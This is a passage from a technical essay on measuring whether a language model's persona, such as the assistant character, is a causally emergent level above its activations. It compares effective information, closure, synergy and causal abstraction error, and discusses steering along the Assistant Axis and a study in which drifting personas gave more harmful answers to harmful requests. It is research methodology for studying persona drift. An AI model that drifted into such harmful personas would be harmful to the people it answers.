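Switching to CP doesn't solve this, because CP rises from 0.461 to 0.658 even with matched distributions. The grouping would fail Hoel's consistency check because of the error over two steps, but the extension to all partitions doesn't require that check. Hoel says in *I figured out how to engineer emergence* that the new theory negates older criticisms, and that one can build higher-level tables that preserve both the dynamics and the effects of interventions. Such tables exist for some groupings, but no fixed two-row table can do this for the wavering assistant, because the chance of a switch falls after the first step.

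According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, later work proposes another repair, which requires both high EI at the higher level and higher-level states that predict lower-level ones to a set accuracy. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) instead accepts ambiguous interventions and states the probability of each lower-level way to carry out a higher-level intervention. In its climate example, many different wind maps can produce the same value of a wind variable. The second repair seems more useful for personas. A system prompt, a persona vector and a long drifting conversation may each reach the same persona value through different activations, and an experimenter can at least record which method produced which activations.

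### Hoel's replies

Hoel (2021), in *A primer on causal emergence*, answers Aaronson by arguing that interventions at a level should be defined in terms of that level. Matching the higher-level and lower-level distributions for a light switch would mean weighting "up" and "down" by the atoms that make up each, which nobody who tests a switch does. Likewise, a randomised trial of cancer treatments divides patients evenly among treatments, which does not divide them evenly among molecular states. Hoel says that if higher-level interventions had to be weighted by lower-level states, no higher-level causal relationship could be defined on its own.

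The persona toy example supports this. If it has 70 assistant states instead of seven, and the experimenter still chooses evenly among states, the matched information falls from 0.253 to 0.035 bits, even though the persona affects the next persona exactly as before. The problem is severe for activations, because the number of states depends on how finely someone divides them. So Hoel is right that a uniform distribution over lower-level states is a poor standard for judging a persona.

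The reply is much weaker against matching from the top down, where the experimenter sets each persona with probability one half and divides that probability among its realisers. Both levels then carry 0.531 bits, however many realisers there are. Hoel objects that this treats the lower level as if it were the higher one. But an experimenter working with exact states may choose how often to set each one, and the states are no less exact because the experimenter knows which persona each one realises.

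Hoel also argues that we must either give up on comparing levels fairly or accept that causal emergence is possible whenever the intervention distributions can differ. A third option is to compare the levels' channel capacities, meaning the most information each level can carry under its own best intervention distribution. Setting a persona requires setting one of its realisers, so every way of sending information through personas is also a way of sending it through activation states. By the data processing inequality, the lower level's capacity is therefore at least as high as the higher level's. In the toy persona example, both capacities are 0.531 bits.

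This suggests a more modest reading of the original theory. Hoel (2016) linked causal emergence to channel capacity, and a gain in EI shows that trying the higher-level states equally often comes closer to that capacity than trying the lower-level states equally often. If personas show such a gain, experimenters will learn more from testing them equally often than from testing activation states equally often, but the gain gives no reason to think that the persona level has causal information that the activations lack.

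In another of Hoel's examples, the lower level consists of four elements, A, B, C and D, and the higher level leaves out D. Hoel says that a matched comparison would force the experimenter to leave out D at the lower level as well, so that both levels would be the same. Aaronson's condition doesn't require this. If the experimenter randomises all four elements independently and then ignores D, the distribution over the other three is still uniform, and the levels match with D in place. (Freezing D at one value is a different case, because it changes the system that the experimenter is testing.)

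Hoel also objects that with any other distribution the measure is no longer EI and can no longer be broken down into determinism, degeneracy and size. He is right by definition that it is no longer EI, but the algebraic breakdown still works because the formula for CP above holds for any distribution. The terms do lose some of their meaning, since a system in which every state has its own unique effect gets a degeneracy above zero when the experimenter sets states unevenly.

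A separate reply concerns observed distributions. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, point out that a light switch's power over its bulb would then depend on how often people used the switch. A system that had settled permanently into one state would contain no causation at all. The problem would be severe for deployed language models, which presumably spend most of their time as the assistant. If the other persona in the toy came up one time in a hundred, the persona would carry only 0.025 bits, because it would hardly vary.

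This is a good argument against using observed frequencies alone, but it doesn't answer Aaronson, who began with a uniform distribution of interventions over the lower-level states. Two distributions can match even if neither was observed. Comolatti and Hoel also admit that uniform interventions can be absurd. If a friend fails to water a plant and it dies, a uniform choice among all possible waterers gives the Queen of England as much weight as the friend. They favour local interventions, which compare a state only with states close to it. This could make a large difference for personas, because activations close to an assistant state will probably also be assistant states. The exact state will then look unnecessary almost entirely because of how the interventions were chosen.

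The best-supported reply is that gains do not depend on EI or on uniform interventions. Comolatti and Hoel tested their dozen measures with uniform, observed and local distributions, and found cases of causal emergence in every combination except overall EI with the observed distribution. They accept that Aaronson had pointed out this exception. They add that even then, some individual transitions are stronger at the higher level, although the average over all transitions is not. Their main model has two equal groups, so all three distributions are the same at the higher level, but they also found gains in models with unequal groups.

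Emergence also appears under measures other than EI, but this does not save the claim about bits, because the single exception is an instance of a theorem that holds for every matched distribution. The measures that still show gains quantify other things, such as how much a cause raises the probability of its effect, and they compare exact effects at one level with grouped effects at the other. Hoel has since acknowledged that the original theory needed uniform interventions to detect emergence and that a theory of emergence should not depend on such an assumption, but still recommends them for the reason given in the light-switch example.

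Hoel also thinks critics could make a better argument, which is that nobody has proved EI to be the best or only measure of causation. Nobody has proved this of CP or the dozen alternatives either.

### What a persona test has to report

No single distribution settles the dispute, so a persona test should report results for at least three. One sets the states evenly at each level, as Hoel recommends. Another sets the activation states evenly and lets the grouping fix how often each persona occurs. The last sets the personas evenly and spreads each one over its realisers. For each of these, the report should give the raw information in bits beside both versions of CP. For the toy with seven assistant states and one other, the results are:

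| Intervention distribution | Level | Information, bits | CP (determinism and specificity) | CP (sufficiency and necessity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even at each level | States | 0.253 | 0.084 | 0.091 |
| | Personas | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.640 |
| Even over states, matched | States | 0.253 | 0.084 | 0.091 |
| | Personas | 0.253 | 0.253 | 0.640 |
| Even over personas, matched | States | 0.531 | 0.177 | 0.360 |
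| | Personas | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.640 |

Comparing the first pair of rows with the others shows that the gain in bits comes from the choice of distribution. Both CP gains remain in the other rows, but their size varies. A laboratory that published only the first pair could claim that personas carry twice as much causal information as activations.

The report should also state how many states each level has, since the divisor depends on it, and which alternatives went into the necessity score. To deal with ambiguity, it should give the effect of each persona value separately for each realiser the experimenter used. If two ways of setting "assistant" lead to clearly different replies, their average is a poor estimate of what the persona does, whichever distribution the experimenter chose.

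## Closure, synergy and causal abstraction

EI identified "assistant" as a unit even though its two realisers, steady and wavering, had different effects. A grouping with a high EI score is informative, but it can still misdescribe the system. Two ideas from neighbouring fields, closure and causal abstraction, directly test whether a grouping is accurate. A third, synergy, compares a system with its separate parts.

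### Closure

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, take computer programs as their model. When a computer runs c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, but not on the physical details of the transistors that hold them. A programmer can therefore predict and control the program without looking at the hardware. They ask when other systems have a higher level with this kind of independence, and define three forms of it.

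A higher level is informationally closed if the detailed states don't help to predict its future for someone who already knows its own history. Suppose we know which persona is active now. Would the activations improve our prediction of the next persona? In the notation of the matching argument, C is the detailed current state, M the current persona and N the next one. For a single step, informational closure then means that

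I(C;N|M) = 0

We can call the quantity on the left the closure gap.

Two detailed histories of the activations belong to the same class if they give the same probabilities for every possible future of the persona. The persona's own histories can be sorted into classes by the same rule. The persona is causally closed if the two sets of classes correspond one to one. Every difference in the activations that changes these probabilities then shows up at the persona level. Rosas and colleagues prove that a level is causally closed exactly when it is informationally closed.

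They also warn that closure supports claims about interventions only if the data include everything relevant; otherwise it supports only claims about prediction. We can record all the activations of an open model, but the user's next message comes from outside the model, so a closure test would have to replay the same user messages each time. The proofs also assume a process whose statistics stay the same over time, which is not true of a conversation that drifts.

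The last form, computational closure, is defined using the simplest machine that could generate each level's behaviour. Each state of such a machine is a class of histories that predict the same future at that level. A higher level is computationally closed if one can build its machine by merging states of the lower level's machine. For a persona that depends only on the current activations, informational closure guarantees computational closure, but the reverse is false. Rosas and colleagues show this with a chain of four states. In a persona version of their example, the model is the assistant in states 1 and 2, and the character that says it is conscious in states 3 and 4. States 1 and 3 lead to state 1 or 2, and states 2 and 4 lead to state 3 or 4, with equal probability in each case.

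If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of personas looks like a series of fair coin flips. A one-state machine can generate such a sequence, and merging all the states of any machine leaves one state, so the persona is computationally closed. But the exact state determines the next persona, so the closure gap is one full bit. Unlike informational closure, computational closure can also depend on how often the system starts in each state, so informational closure is more useful to an experimenter who sets states deliberately.

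The wavering assistant is a milder failure of closure. If the experimenter sets its three detailed states equally often, the closure gap is 0.072 bits, the same as the loss from grouping in the matched comparison. Knowing the persona's history doesn't remove the gap. After two assistant steps in a row, the chance of a switch falls from 0.1 to 0.06, but knowing whether the assistant is steady or wavering still adds about 0.11 bits of information.

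A real persona will almost certainly fail the exact condition, because activations also hold the topic, the user's requests and other things that could affect which character speaks next. Measuring how far the persona falls short is therefore more informative than testing whether it passes. In the wavering example, the persona supplies 90% of the available information about the next persona, which would be an impressive result in a language model.

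Rosas and colleagues also give an example from neural networks. A Hopfield network is a simple model of memory in which neurons switch on or off according to weighted input from the others, and the weights store several patterns. The higher-level variable lists how similar the current activity is to each stored pattern. These similarities alone determine the probabilities for the network's next state, so the higher level is closed. This closure follows from the formula for the network's weights. Training a language model doesn't guarantee the same closure, even if the model's characters resemble stored patterns.

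### What closure leaves out

The data processing inequality implies that the persona can never predict the next persona better than the activations do. A closed persona predicts it equally well, so closure does not show a predictive gain over the activations. Closure is still relevant to the exclusion argument, because it means that the extra detail in the activations does not help predict later personas once the current persona is known.

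Some variables are also closed for uninteresting reasons. Rosas and colleagues concede that a component of pure noise is closed, since nothing helps to predict it, and so is a variable with the same value for every state. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* similarly criticizes consistency criteria in general because collapsing all detailed states into one satisfies them. Hoel's theory uses its consistency check only to decide which groupings are admissible, and has a separate test for whether the score rises.

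Rosas and colleagues address the problem by looking at the machines that generate the processes. They classify noise and constants as trivial because a one-state machine can generate either. They also treat two copies of the same process as one computation, which would be useful if two layers of a network carried the same persona signal.

This remedy excludes levels that carry no information about their own future, but it sets no minimum for how much they must carry. If the eight-state conversation with two personas kept its persona with probability 0.51 instead of 0.9, the persona would still be closed. Its machine would have two states, so it would count as non-trivial, even though the current persona would carry only about 0.0003 bits of information about the next one.

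### Synergy

Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than the parts*, review a theory in which emergence is a relation between a whole and its parts. It uses partial information decomposition, which splits the information that two sources carry about a target:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Each source carries the redundant part on its own, and only the two together carry the synergistic part. For example, either eye alone supplies information about colour, but stereoscopic depth requires both eyes.

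In this theory, a higher-level feature is causally emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no part carries alone. Emergence of order k is stricter, requiring that no group of k or fewer parts carries that information. A system can have emergent features of order k only if its parts carry synergistic information of that order about the future. This synergy consists of downward causation, where the feature predicts the future of particular parts, and causal decoupling, where it predicts its own future but not that of any particular part.

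Two switches illustrate the difference between causal decoupling and downward causation. Suppose both are set at random at each step, except that the number switched on stays odd if it was odd and even if it was even. If all four starting positions are equally likely, knowing one switch's position doesn't help predict the next step, but knowing both is enough to predict whether the next number will be odd or even, which is 1 bit of causal decoupling. Suppose instead that the first switch turns on if exactly one switch was on before and off otherwise, while the second is set at random. The two positions together then predict the first switch's next position, which neither does alone, so this is downward causation.

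For a persona, the corresponding question is whether it carries information about the rest of the conversation that no single unit of the network carries. It may well, since the Assistant Axis combines thousands of activations. But this would not refute the sceptic's claim that all the activations together do the causing, because the test compares the persona only with single units or small groups of them. The full set of activations contains all the information that the persona carries.

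The answer also depends on what counts as a part. The two switches can also be described by the position of the first switch and whether the number switched on is odd. Under the original rule, the second variable predicts its own future and the synergy disappears, although nothing about the switches has changed. Similarly, rotating a network's activation space could make the Assistant Axis a single coordinate. A persona defined by that axis would then be one of the parts and could not be emergent relative to them. Mediano and colleagues consider this dependence appropriate for a theory of parts and wholes. That is reasonable, but it gives the experimenter another choice that can determine the result.

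The theory has the practical advantage that an experimenter can estimate a system's total capacity for emergence without proposing any higher-level variable. For the same reason, a positive capacity doesn't show that the persona is the feature responsible. Mediano and colleagues allow a causal reading of the result if the probabilities come from interventions and some further conditions hold, and otherwise only a predictive one.

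### Synergy in artificial agents

Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, measured synergy inside neural networks that learned by trial and error. The six tasks ranged from balancing a pendulum to surviving in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. For each task, they combined two learning algorithms with two network designs and trained ten agents per combination. They tested each agent for ten episodes at each of 21 points during training, for 50,400 episodes in total.

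The study examined a layer of 64 numbers from which each agent computed its actions. A full decomposition of 64 parts is intractable, so the study divided the layer into two halves, averaged each half and measured how much the whole predicted beyond the two averages. The resulting score is the sum of downward causation and causal decoupling.

They then measured how closely changes in this score aligned with improvements in reward, on a scale from −1 to 1. Over all of training, the alignment was 0.99 for the pendulum and 1.00 for landing a spacecraft, but only 0.35 and 0.49 for two of the walking robots, and −0.95 for Crafter. From step to step, it was close to zero in every task. These alignment values did not differ significantly from those of standard measures such as entropy and autocorrelation.

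The predictive results are somewhat better evidence that synergy matters. When measured over the first fifth of training, synergy predicted an agent's final reward better than any single standard measure in all six tasks. All the standard measures together predicted it better than synergy did in four tasks, but adding synergy to them improved the prediction in three. Pigozzi and Levin say that the results can't establish whether synergy drives learning. The agents also had no personas, and the "whole" was an uninterpreted summary of one layer.

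*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used personas in groups of models. Ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The copies couldn't see each other's guesses or the size of the group, and their only feedback was whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings above and below the target, so they need to behave differently.

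Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona with a name, an occupation, personality traits and values. In the third, the agents also received an instruction to think about what the others might do.

Synergy appeared in all three conditions, including the one without personas. One of Riedl's tests measures whether the group's total error predicts its own future better than the agents' separate guesses do. After corrections for bias, the evidence that it does was strongest without personas (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) and weakest with personas plus the extra instruction (p = 0.02). This evidence comes from the pooled data. Before the corrections, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the test at the 0.05 level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, although the combined result was highly significant.

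Personas made the agents differ from each other more consistently, and the extra instruction increased this further. The current guesses of three agents reliably predicted the group's later error only with that instruction, and even then they predicted it no better than the guesses of the best pair. Success rates did not differ significantly between conditions.

In Riedl's experiment the parts were whole agents, and the higher-level variable was the group's error. The persona was a treatment that made the agents different, so the experiment didn't test whether a persona inside one model has emergent causal information. On Beckmann and Butlin's stricter definition, the assigned roles may have been shallow imitations on top of the usual assistant rather than personas.

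### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction treats a higher-level description as a causal model in its own right and checks its predictions by intervening below. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, give the condition in roughly this form:

H(do(m)) = τ(L(do(c))) for every detailed state c that realises m

Here L is the detailed model, H is the higher-level model, and τ maps detailed states to higher-level ones. If both models are probabilistic, the two sides are probability distributions.

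To test a persona, one would set it to "assistant" in the higher-level model and record the model's prediction for the next persona. One would then put the network into an activation state that realises "assistant", let it run and classify the resulting persona. The predicted and observed personas should match for every activation state that realises "assistant". If they do, intervening and coarse-graining commute, which means that their order does not change the result.

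The condition addresses ambiguous interventions. For the wavering assistant, the grouped table gives a chance of switching that is 0.1 too high for one realiser and 0.1 too low for the other. Both realisers therefore violate the condition, even though the table is correct on average.

Méloux and colleagues turn the condition into a score, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). They draw many interventions, measure the distance between the two answers for each one and average the distances. Errors in opposite directions therefore can't cancel, although they could if the effects were averaged first. In the top-down version, the experimenter draws a higher-level value and then one of its realisers. In the bottom-up version, the experimenter draws a detailed state and looks up its higher-level value. If we measure distance by the difference in the probability of a switch, the wavering assistant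 has an error of 0.05 when we set the two personas equally often, and 0.067 when we set the three detailed states equally often. The intervention distribution matters here too, but only for the size of an error, because both versions give zero if the persona model is exactly right for every realiser.

A map from activations to a persona could also be built in two stages, first compressing the activations, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did, and then reading a persona from the compressed state. Méloux and colleagues prove that, for a suitable distance and compatible intervention distributions, the total error is at most the sum of the errors at the two stages.

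Many explanations leave out part of the system. Defining a persona by a direction at one middle layer, for instance, implies that nothing else in the network affects later personas. Méloux and colleagues test such claims for faithfulness by randomly disturbing the parts that the map ignores and checking whether the higher-level outcome changes. This test would be especially valuable for personas, because an instruction to play a demon stays in the KV cache, where it can influence later replies without passing through the persona variable.

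### The benchmark

Méloux and colleagues tested more than thirty measures to find out which can be used to recognise a good explanation. They used ten simulated systems whose correct higher-level descriptions are known, including a gas of interacting particles, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, a computer processor and a small transformer whose weights implement a known sorting program. For each system, they also created invalid cases by changing the explanation, the map or the system. Some measures compared only the outputs of the two levels, while others were based on how outputs respond to inputs, what information the internal states hold or what happens under interventions.

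Measures based on causal abstraction were best at separating valid from invalid explanations. Many other measures applied to only some of the systems, gave high errors to correct explanations, or missed incorrect ones.

Méloux and colleagues also constructed six small cases in which a wrong explanation is hard to detect by observation. In one, the explanation gets an intermediate variable wrong and then compensates for the error, so the output is still right. In another, two supposedly irrelevant variables affect the output through a hidden route, but only when someone disturbs them. Only CAE with the faithfulness test detected all six errors. Without that test, CAE missed the hidden route and a hidden confounder. Interchange intervention accuracy, a measure from neural network research that copies internal states from one run into another, detected only two.

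This is good evidence that matching outputs is not enough, but the evidence for faithfulness tests is narrower. Most of the ten systems have no ignored variables to disturb, so CAE gives the same results on them with and without the test, apart from sampling noise. At most two systems can show whether the test makes a difference, and the appendices disagree about one of those. The case for faithfulness rests mainly on the two constructed examples, which Méloux and colleagues designed to expose this kind of error. In another of the six cases, disturbing the ignored variables raised the error of the correct explanation, which made it harder to distinguish from the incorrect one. Random changes to a language model's activations could likewise raise the error of a valid persona model.

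For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect an invalid explanation almost every time. The number depends on how often the explanation fails. In the transformer experiments the two were inversely proportional, and Méloux and colleagues conclude that the size of the network doesn't matter. Thirty interventions would therefore reveal a persona model that is wrong in a quarter of conversations. If it were wrong in one conversation in a thousand, it would take about 3,000 interventions to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

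The gas simulations show that an explanation can be valid in one range of conditions and fail in another. The ideal gas law had an error of about 0.02 at low density, which rose steadily as the gas became denser and the particles interacted more. A more refined law stayed accurate at higher densities, but both had failed by about nine times the original density. A persona model might likewise be accurate for short, ordinary conversations and fail in long ones that drift, so reports of its error should describe the conversations tested.

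These results are hard to apply to personas for two reasons. First, all the higher-level models in the benchmark are deterministic, whereas a persona model would give probabilities. Second, CAE evaluates a map that someone has already chosen, so a sufficiently contrived map can still pass.

The benchmark did not include EI or CP, and Méloux and colleagues cite the 2013 theory only as background. The most similar measures in the benchmark were scores based on the information bottleneck, a method that looks for compressed descriptions that still predict the output. These scores gave high errors even to valid explanations, but they are too different from EI and CP for the result to apply to those measures.

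### Validity and gain

CAE can't replace EI or CP either, because it is zero both for the full network as an explanation of itself and for a persona variable that has only one value. Some groupings from the earlier examples show that accuracy and gain are separate properties. The experimenter sets the detailed states equally often, and the distributions at the two levels match. The closure gap and the abstraction error both cover a single step.

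| Grouping | Closure gap, bits | Abstraction error | Change in CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate states | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The two personas | 0 | 0 | +0.354 |
| Two states of each persona in both groups | 0 | 0 | −0.177 |
| All eight states in one group | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Three states of one persona with one of the other | 0.090 | 0.150 | −0.148 |
| Steady and wavering assistant merged | 0.072 | 0.067 | +0.197 |

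Four of the six groupings are perfectly accurate, and two raise CP. Only the division into two personas does both. A laboratory using only closure or CAE would also accept the constant and the half-and-half grouping, and one using only CP would also accept the merged assistant.

A persona test therefore needs a validity check and a separate measure of gain. CAE is a better validity check than the closure gap because it uses interventions, although the closure gap is a useful first screen on recorded conversations. Measuring synergy is optional. It would show whether a persona is spread over many units, but not whether the persona model is accurate or whether it gains anything over the full set of activations.

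The experimenter also has to choose a tolerance for the validity check. In their benchmark, Méloux and colleagues counted a measure as good only if it scored valid explanations at 0.10 or below. The merged assistant would pass with a score of 0.067, even though its two realisers differ by 0.2 in the chance of a switch. An average error can hide a difference this large, which is another reason to report results for each realiser separately.

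## Choosing the lower level, the time step and the effect

In the toy examples so far, the lower level had only a few possible states. For a real language model, the main candidates for the lower level are the transcript, the activations at one layer and the whole KV cache.

### The transcript, one layer or the cache

These candidates differ less than they seem. When a provider moves a conversation to another server, the new server usually rebuilds the cache by running the transcript through the model again. Beckmann and Butlin point out that this repeats essentially the same forward passes, except that the model reads its earlier replies instead of sampling them. The new cache therefore matches the old one apart from small rounding differences. Since the transcript and the weights together determine almost everything else, the transcript is a nearly complete state.

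One can also recover the text from the activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, 2025) prove that under standard training, different texts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models, and their algorithm recovers the exact text from one layer's activations at all positions. In an ordinary conversation, transcripts and activation states therefore correspond one to one and carry the same information.

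*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the vectors at any one layer, taken at every position, are enough to determine the next-token probabilities. Copying those vectors from one run into another reproduced the first run's probabilities exactly. But a middle layer is a complete state only for predicting that one token. To predict the token after it, the network also needs the keys and values from the layers below, because the new token has to pass through those layers too.

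If an experimenter edits the activations, for example by adding a persona vector during a reply, the cache will contain values that the transcript alone would not produce. Rebuilding the cache from the transcript would remove every effect of the edit except the words it had already changed. Beckmann and Butlin's cache edit changed the model's answers while the earlier text stayed the same, so the transcript was not the full state in that experiment. A persona test that edits activations should therefore use the whole cache as its lower level. A test that only changes prompts can use the transcript, which is much easier to store.

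### Layers, tokens and turns

| Time step | State | Next state | Does the Markov assumption hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Vectors at one layer, all positions | Vectors at the next layer | Yes, but each layer has its own transition rule |
| One token | Transcript or cache so far | The same with one more token | Yes, if the state includes the whole context |
| One turn | Transcript after a reply | Transcript after the next reply | Only if the user's message is fixed in advance or depends on the transcript alone |

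Stepping through the layers leaves no room for emergence. Each layer computes the next without randomness, and because the vectors at every layer identify the text, no two texts merge on the way. With N texts as starting states, EI is log₂ N bits and CP is already 1, so a persona has nothing to add. An experimenter would get this result for almost any transformer, whatever personas it had. (Coarse rounding of the activations could merge some texts, which the proof does not cover.)

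*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) uses steps of one token and treats every possible text that fits in the context window, the longest text the model can process, as a state. The next token depends only on the current text, so the Markov assumption holds, but the table of transitions is very large. A toy model with two tokens and a window of three has 14 states. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, the table would have about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries. States can recur only once the window is full and the model drops the oldest token for each new one. The table is too large to estimate by counting transitions in recorded conversations, but an experimenter can restart the model from a saved transcript as often as necessary.

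The growing transcript can also inflate the measured causal information. Suppose an experimenter starts from each of 1,000 transcripts equally often and treats the transcript one token later as the effect. The longer transcript contains the shorter one, so it identifies the starting transcript exactly, and the measured information is log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. A model that picked its tokens at random would give the same result. The effect therefore has to include only new text, such as the next token or reply.

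A persona variable that is read at every token may also fail to measure the assistant's persona during the user's messages. In a small preliminary experiment, Beckmann and Butlin ran the conversation about consciousness on Qwen 3 32B twice and tracked the persona coordinate, the projection of the activations onto the Assistant Axis. They left the model alone in one run, and in the other they held it near the assistant end of the axis only while it was writing its replies. The coordinates separated during the replies, as expected. During the user's messages they were nearly identical, so they hardly depended on which persona was answering. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the network uses the axis to represent the user while it processes the user's words.

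This finding comes from one conversation with one model, and the persona may leave traces in other directions during user turns. If the finding holds more widely, though, a chain that steps through every token won't track the persona during user turns. The coordinate at the end of a user's message would be a poor predictor of which persona will reply, and the cache, which still holds the earlier replies, would be a much better one. The persona would then fail a closure test only because the experimenter had measured it in the wrong place. One remedy is to define the persona variable only on the model's own tokens and carry its last value across the user's message. A chain that steps from turn to turn doesn't need this remedy.

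If the time step is one turn, however, the user's messages also affect the persona. Lu and colleagues used the content of 15,000 user messages to predict where the next reply would fall on the Assistant Axis. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on the model's previous position. If that is right, the persona at one turn has little influence of its own on the persona at the next.

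The data are also compatible with a more persistent persona. The regressions did not include the previous position as a predictor, so they cannot separate its influence from the message's. If successive messages were unrelated and nothing else carried over, the message should explain roughly 25% to 40% of the movement, about half the share it explains of the position. The observed figure is much lower, which suggests that something persists between turns. This could be the topic, the persona or both. An experimenter could find out which by sending the same user messages after replies from different personas.

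### Where the uncertainty comes from

In a language model, nearly all the noise that a persona could remove comes from sampling. A persona can also gain if many states share an effect, but whether they do depends on how finely the experimenter describes the effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues. Under this extension, different texts almost surely lead to different next-token probabilities, though the differences may be slight. But if the effect is the token itself, many texts share an effect. Identifying one of a million equally likely transcripts takes 19.9 bits, while a single token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most 15.6.

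Conversations may also converge over many turns. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that, without a human partner, a model settles into the character that training reinforced most. If many starting points lead to the same character, the exact starting state was not necessary for it, which favours the persona level. But if every starting point leads to that character, the current persona carries no information about the later one either.

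Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the system always picks the most likely one, so there is no sampling noise and a persona can gain only from shared effects. At higher temperatures, the starting text stops affecting the chain sooner. In a toy model that Zekri and colleagues trained on zeros and ones, this took about 300 steps at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2, but at 0.2 the starting text still had an effect after a million steps.

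In practice, outputs vary even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that 1,000 runs of a Qwen model on the same request produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The texts differed because a server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were the same.

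The number format can also change a model's output. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du and Khan, 2026) compared two 16-bit formats at temperature zero and found that 49% to 100% of prompts gave different outputs, depending on the model and benchmark. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), over 90% of one model's answers to mathematics problems varied between hardware and software set-ups with 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit arithmetic. An experimenter who wants a noise-free lower level has to fix both the batching and the number format.

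Sampling is random only in a limited sense, because software draws its random numbers from a generator that the experimenter can control. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) treats these numbers as outside variables, which makes the next token a deterministic function of the text and a random number. Counting the random numbers, or the seed that generates them, as part of the exact state changes how that state compares with the persona. In the toy conversation with two equally large personas, the exact state without the random numbers carries 0.531 bits about the next persona, the same amount as the current persona. With the random numbers included, the state determines the next persona and so carries the full 1 bit, while the current persona still carries 0.531 bits.

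Hoel considers the possibility that all uncertainty is just ignorance. He replies that a causal model without uncertainty would have to cover the whole universe, leaving nobody outside to intervene. This reply does not work for language models, because anyone who runs an open model can set the seed from outside.

There is still a good case for leaving the seed out. Simmons separates the variables an observer can set from those the observer can't, and people who chat with a model usually can't choose the seed. A claim about a persona is also normally about how it tends to behave across many samples. However, a persona test could use recorded random numbers to compare two personas under identical random draws. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes how to store the random numbers behind one text, change the prompt and then replay them.

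### The next persona, the text or an action

Hoel's calculations use a different effect at each level, and much of the gain can disappear if both levels use the same effect. In the toy conversation, CP was 0.177 for the eight states and 0.531 for the two personas. With the next persona as the effect at both levels, the eight states also carry 0.531 of a possible 1 bit, so CP is 0.531 at both levels.

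This calculation divides by the logarithm of the number of effects. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of causes would restore the gain, and Hoel's formula doesn't determine which to use because it assumes the two numbers are equal. If the levels share the effect and the divisor, and their intervention distributions match, the data processing inequality rules out any gain on this version of CP, but the version based on sufficiency and necessity can still rise.

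Exact wording is a poor choice of effect because a persona doesn't determine most of it. Identical tokens can also stand for different actions. In an example from *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a model playing a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene there is a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Comparing tokens would treat these as the same action, so the paper adds a variable for what an action means in its context, such as whether it is cautious. A persona test could classify whole replies in the same way.

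Actions taken with tools, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are often easier to classify than prose. If the model must choose from a short list of single-token options, the experimenter can read the exact probability of each action from the network and avoid sampling error. But the tool's output goes back into the conversation, and it may differ between runs for reasons unrelated to the persona. Pona and colleagues therefore model the randomness in the action separately from the randomness in the environment. The cleanest effect to measure is the first action after the intervention, before the environment has responded.

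### Setting and reading the same vector

The next persona is a risky choice of effect if the experimenter sets and measures it with the same vector. The method that Lu and colleagues used to keep a model near the assistant replaces the activations h at a layer with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is 4 and τ is 10, the formula adds 6v and the position becomes 10. The position measured at that layer will then be 10, whatever the model writes. An experimenter who alternated between τ = 10 and τ = 20 would find one bit of mutual information between τ and the measured position, even if the replies never changed.

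Reading the position at a later layer does not fully solve this, because each layer adds to the running vector and the extra 6v remains in it unless a later layer cancels it. Reading a layer below the edited ones during a later reply is safer. Layer 32 receives input only from the layers below it, so an edit at layer 46 can affect layer 32 of a later token only through the words the model has written in the meantime.

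An independent score for behaviour avoids the problem. Lu and colleagues used one in their experiment with role-play and harmful requests. They measured the position on the axis from 2,750 first replies, and a separate language model judged the answers to the 440 harmful requests that followed each one. In a check on 200 answers, this judge agreed with a human 91.6% of the time. The correlation between position and harm was 0.39 to 0.52, and the method did not guarantee a correlation. A causal version of the experiment would set the position during the first reply and leave the second reply unedited.

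The judge also detected a difference that the axis does not capture. The demon role gave more harmful answers than the angel role, although both lie at a similar distance from the assistant. A judge can provide this kind of check only if its ratings were not used to build the persona variable.

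## Mapping activations to a persona variable

A persona test needs a rule that turns activations into a persona value. Most existing rules start from directions in activation space. They differ in how researchers find the directions and in whether they produce a label or a position on a scale.

### Persona vectors

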